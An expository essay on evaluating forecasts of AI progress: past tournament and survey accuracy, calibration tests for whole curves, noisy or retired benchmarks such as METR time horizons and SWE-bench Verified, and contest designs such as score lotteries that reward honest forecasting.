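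In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025 the organisers could settle 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the report on the forecasts' accuracy. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes. QuALITY is a reading test with long texts, and the last row is for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

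| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

How strongly this favours the experts depends on how closely linked the forecasters thought the four outcomes were. The calculations below treat each column as one person's forecast. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening and the superforecasters' imply 1 in 32,000, so the record favours the experts by a factor of 65. If the outcomes were as closely linked as these probabilities allow, the chances are 8.6% and 2.3%, and the factor is less than 4. Nobody asked the participants which assumption was closer to their view.

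Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

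Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* explains why a short record can favour a worse forecaster. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in ten years. If it doesn't happen, someone who always said 0% will score better than someone who correctly said 2%. Similarly, if a curve will eventually bend, the person who extends the straight line will look like the best forecaster until it does.

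The AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, surveyed 421 people about what would happen in 2025. Most of them read its newsletter or followed it on social media, and many worked in AI and expected very rapid progress. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and the last column shows how many of these intervals contained the outcome.

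| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The median forecasts were mostly close to the outcomes, except on Cybench, where some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill. About 81% of the 684 intervals contained the outcome, which looks like almost perfect calibration, but the survey covers only five outcomes. All 149 people who forecast RE-Bench, for example, were scored against the same result. The standard error would be 1.5 percentage points if the intervals were independent, but they are not, and the five outcomes also have causes in common. If the correlation between benchmarks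 were 0.5, the five outcomes would provide only as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

The FrontierMath result also makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Midway through, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. The median of responses before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median of later responses was about 10% above it. The combined median was right because these errors offset each other.

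Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so a year of benchmark results did little to settle their disagreement. The survey's forecasts were less accurate on other questions, such as the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where the median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, but soon judged that the 2026 time-horizon forecast described earlier was too low.

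*2025 in AI predictions* (2025) found that most published predictions for 2025 overestimated AI progress, although people who make bold public predictions probably expect more progress than most people do. Whether forecasts are typically too high or too low therefore depends on who makes them and when.

None of these evaluations scored several dates or benchmarks jointly. The organisers had collected a separate distribution for each target, so to compute a joint score they would have had to assume how the targets depended on each other, and the score would then have tested their own assumption.

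### Calibration for whole curves

A set of 90% intervals is well calibrated if about 90% of them contain the outcome. This share can be very misleading on a single curve. If forecaster A is right, the outcome keeps the same rank on every date, so ten 90% intervals will either all contain it or all miss it. A perfectly calibrated A therefore has a 10% chance of scoring zero out of ten.

A 90% *simultaneous band* is a forecast that the curve has a 90% chance of staying inside the band on every date. Ten separate 90% intervals, one for each date, don't generally form such a band. The chance that they all hold is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, if the dates are independent, and 90% if they are fully dependent. With independent dates, each interval would have to cover 98.95% to give a 90% chance for all ten, which would make the intervals 56% wider for normal distributions.

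Someone with sample paths can widen the band until 90% of the paths stay inside it throughout. If only a fan chart is available, they can use 99% intervals instead. Each interval has a 1% chance of missing the curve, so the chance that at least one of ten misses is at most 10%, even if the misses are correlated. But one curve still tests the band only once, since it either stays inside throughout or doesn't.

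With many curves, *rank histograms* show more. For a single date, the analyst counts how many of M sample values lie below the outcome, which gives the outcome one of M + 1 possible ranks. Over many forecasts, each rank should be equally common. A U-shaped histogram, with too many extreme ranks, means the forecasts were too narrow. A hump in the middle means they were too wide, and a slope means they were consistently too high or too low.

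Curves have no obvious order, so the analyst first reduces each one to a number, the *pre-rank*, and then ranks the outcome's number among those of the forecast paths. *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms* (Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz, 2013) proposed two pre-ranks. The first is the average of a curve's ranks on the separate dates. The second, *band depth*, measures how central a curve is by counting, on each date, the pairs of other curves that have one member above it and one below.

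Suppose we compare four forecast paths with one outcome on three dates. If the outcome ranks third of five on every date, its average rank is 3, and four pairs of paths enclose it on each date. If it ranks first, then fifth, then third, its average rank is still 3, but no pair encloses it on the first two dates, so band depth correctly shows it as unusual.

Both methods are sensitive to errors in the forecast's dependence between dates. If the real curve tends to stay high or low across dates but the forecast paths jump around, the paths' average ranks cluster in the middle while the outcome's is often extreme. With fully dependent outcomes, independent forecasts, many paths and T dates, the variance of the outcome's average rank is about T times that of a forecast path's. The histogram is then U-shaped even though the forecast for each date is perfectly calibrated.

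Thorarinsdottir and colleagues demonstrated this with five dates and 19 paths. Neighbouring dates had a correlation of 0.72 in the simulated outcomes and 0.61 in the forecasts, and the histograms showed a clear U shape. An older method, which counts how many curves lie entirely below a given one, became almost useless with 15 dates because most curves cross and have none entirely below them. However, the histograms used 10,000 simulated outcomes, and an AI curve would provide only one outcome.

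*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) uses simpler pre-ranks: a curve's average level, its variance across dates, and the typical difference between neighbouring dates relative to that variance. Each mainly detects one kind of error, which makes the histogram easier to interpret. Allen and colleagues point out that a single outcome can't cleanly separate errors in spread from errors in dependence, because the levels on different dates will be close together if they depend strongly on each other or if each date has little uncertainty. For AI, an analyst would also have to subtract a reference trend first, or the variance would mostly reflect growth.

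Knüppel and colleagues use a proper score to reduce the curve to a number. They compare the outcome's score with the scores the forecast's paths would have received had they come true. In their example, each of two quantities has twice the variance the forecaster expects, so the forecaster's average log score is one nat worse than the forecast implies. The difference has a standard deviation of two nats, so its average reaches two standard errors after 16 outcomes.

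If the forecast is a set of sample paths, the energy score can replace the log score. The analyst should draw new paths for the comparison, because a path from the original set is at zero distance from itself and so scores too well. Allen and colleagues found that without this step, almost every histogram leaned the same way, whatever the error. A single AI curve gives only one rank. If the curve scores worse than 99% of the new paths, something is probably wrong with the forecast, but the rank doesn't show what. An ordinary rank proves little, since even the log score needed eight curves for an 80% chance of detecting forecast P's missing correlation.

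### Outcomes that move after the forecast

These tests assume that the outcome is known exactly, which is far from true of METR's time horizons. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, but METR's task set contained only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and on none of the six that take two to four, most of which were in cybersecurity. The fitted curve put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes.

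METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval spans 3.5 doublings, or about a year of progress at a doubling every 3.6 months. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. When a METR employee replaced the S-curve with a straight line, growth still looked exponential, and another reader got a similar trend without assuming any particular curve. METR has since revised its tasks, and its *Notes* include Alexander Barry's analysis of how modelling choices affect the estimates.

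Measurement noise makes good forecasters look overconfident. The Opus 4.5 interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for the true horizon is well calibrated and has a standard deviation of one doubling. The measured horizon will vary around their median with a standard deviation of about 1.3 doublings, so their 80% interval will contain the measurement only 66% of the time.

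If the scorer instead averages the score over a distribution of plausible outcomes centred on METR's estimate, the noise enters twice, once in the measurement and once in the scoring. The forecaster would then do best by reporting a standard deviation of 1.6. Averaging works if the scorer uses a distribution for the true horizon that also takes into account what was plausible before the measurement, and if forecasters trust that distribution. It is simpler to ask for the number that METR will publish and let forecasters include the noise in their forecasts.

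Benchmarks with an answer key can change too. The AI Digest survey first used 66.3% as the OSWorld outcome and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the median forecast. The share of forecast intervals that contained the outcome may still be based on the old figure. OSWorld's maintainers had changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. For FrontierMath, the survey gave respondents OpenAI's figure of about 25% for o3 as a starting point but used Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%, to determine the outcome.

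Small rules about which results count can matter as much as a year of progress. In 2023, a method that combined many attempts at each MATH problem would have raised the record by about ten points, but it didn't count because its developers had trained on forbidden data. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool for running code. Readers disagreed about whether that would count on Metaculus, where the rule against calculators was in a comment under a related question.

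A good question therefore states:

- which frozen version of the tasks counts, and who runs them;
- which tools, training data and numbers of attempts are allowed;
- how to treat cheating and faulty problems;
- which publication settles the question, and until what date the organiser will accept corrections.

Even so, resolving questions takes work. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed in June 2025 and was scheduled to resolve on 29 August, but it was still unresolved in October.

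### Benchmarks that retire

Some benchmarks stop being useful before a long forecast comes due. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of its problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The tests can also be too lenient. METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing solutions by recent AI agents. A forecaster who predicts the score correctly may therefore still be wrong about what models can do.

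When Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. LEAP's FrontierMath forecasts run until 2031, so organisers of such long questions need a rule for handling a benchmark's retirement.

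Cancelling a question when its benchmark is retired distorts forecasts, as does throwing out levels not reached in time. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 70% chance that the record passes 90% by 2028, and a 60% chance that it does so and the benchmark's owner then retires it. If retirement cancels the question, only the other 40% of futures count. The record passes 90% in a quarter of those, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 25% instead of 70%.

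A cap avoids this problem for a benchmark that retires because models have become too good. The organiser announces in advance that all scores above, say, 95% will count as 95%. Once the record reaches the cap, the outcome for every later date is certain, even if nobody runs the benchmark again. A cap doesn't help with a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, which lost its value while scores were still below that level. For such a benchmark, the organiser would have to promise to keep running a frozen copy, or name a successor and a method of converting scores before the forecasts come in.

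### Scoring before the last date

Organisers of a five-year forecast usually want some results before the five years are up. The joint log score makes this easy because each new date adds a term and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. The energy score doesn't split up this way, so they have to recalculate it with each new date, but it is still proper at every stage for the dates included.

An early ranking of forecasters may mostly reflect noise, because after one year the gap between the slowest and fastest families of curves in the AI 2027 model is about half the measurement error for Claude Opus 4.5.

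A test that wrongly rejects a good forecaster 5% of the time when run once will do so more often if someone repeats it every few months until it rejects. Allen and colleagues recommend *e-values*, which remain valid however often one looks. An e-value works like a bet against the forecaster. Suppose a critic suspects that outcomes land in the top fifth of someone's forecasts 60% of the time, not 20%. The critic's stake triples each time an outcome lands there and halves each time one doesn't. If the forecasts are calibrated, the critic gains nothing on average (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1), and the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 times its initial value is at most 5%.

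Three misses in a row would multiply the stake by 27. Multiplying this way is valid if the forecaster makes a new one-year forecast after each result, but not for a fan chart drawn at the start. If A's forecast is right, an outcome in the top fifth in year 1 stays there, so the chance of three in a row is 20%, compared with 0.8% if the years are independent.

A forecast can also be scored early by comparing it with a later, better-informed one. Steinhardt did this in 2023 with the tournament's forecasts for 2024. Metaculus gave the MATH record a 25% chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile and the MMLU record a 50% chance, whereas the superforecasters' own forecasts implied 5% for each. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%. Averaging a proper score over the later forecast rewards honesty only if participants expect that forecast to be unbiased.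 Someone who thinks the crowd will still be too cautious next year can expect a better interim score from predicting the crowd's forecast than from reporting their own.

### When only the winner gets paid

Proper scores reward honesty if forecasters care about their expected score, but in most contests they care about their rank. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, where one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. If the first instead reports more than 90%, they win if the event happens, so by their own estimate they have an 80% chance of winning.

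This has happened in practice. The winner of a 2017 contest on predicting American college basketball, run on the data-science platform Kaggle, modelled both the games and what competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Asking more questions can make honesty the better strategy again, as many organisers believe, but this depends on how independent the questions are. Suppose the two forecasters face 100 independent events, each with a true chance of 80%. The first now has an 87% chance of getting the better total Brier score by honestly reporting 80%, and less than a one in a thousand chance by reporting 95%. But if the 100 questions are about dates and levels on one curve, and the events all happen together or not at all, the chances are 20% for honesty and 80% for exaggeration, as with a single question. Real curves lie somewhere between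 these two cases.

Even with many questions, forecasters may not report their true beliefs. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) identifies conditions under which they won't in contests where the highest total score wins. Some newer contest designs keep reports close to forecasters' true beliefs, but *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) assumes that participants consider all events independent, which is implausible for successive dates on a curve. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) addresses the harder case of events that depend on each other.

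Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without an element of chance can always make honesty the only best strategy. Their alternative is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. Let Rᵢ be forecaster i's score on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher being better here. Among n forecasters, the chance of winning is

(1/n) · (1 + Rᵢ − average score of the others)

The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 1. Each forecaster's chance rises linearly with their own proper score, and nobody can influence the others' scores, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. In the example with two forecasters, the first expects a 50.5% chance of winning if they report 80% and a 49.4% chance if they report 95%.

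The single lottery encourages honest forecasts, but it makes the prize depend mostly on luck. Witkowski and colleagues reduce the luck by holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. Their version assumes that learning about one event wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about the others, so it doesn't suit the dates on a curve. The single lottery allows any dependence between events. An organiser could run it with one score for the whole curve, as long as that score is bounded, as the kernel score with a Gaussian kernel is.

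Paying everyone according to their score removes the need for a lottery, but costs more to administer and attracts less attention than one large prize. It may not make people cooperate either. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that common scoring rules give forecasters a reason to keep useful information to themselves. Sempere suggests putting people into teams, so that they gain from sharing at least with their teammates.

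Published leaderboards can bring back the incentive to gamble even when the payments are fair. A forecaster who is far behind after two years of a four-year contest, and who cares only about finishing first, has little reason to submit an honest revision, because an extreme forecast offers at least a small chance of overtaking everyone. If that forecast succeeds, it will look like foresight, and readers can't tell from one realised curve that it was a gamble.
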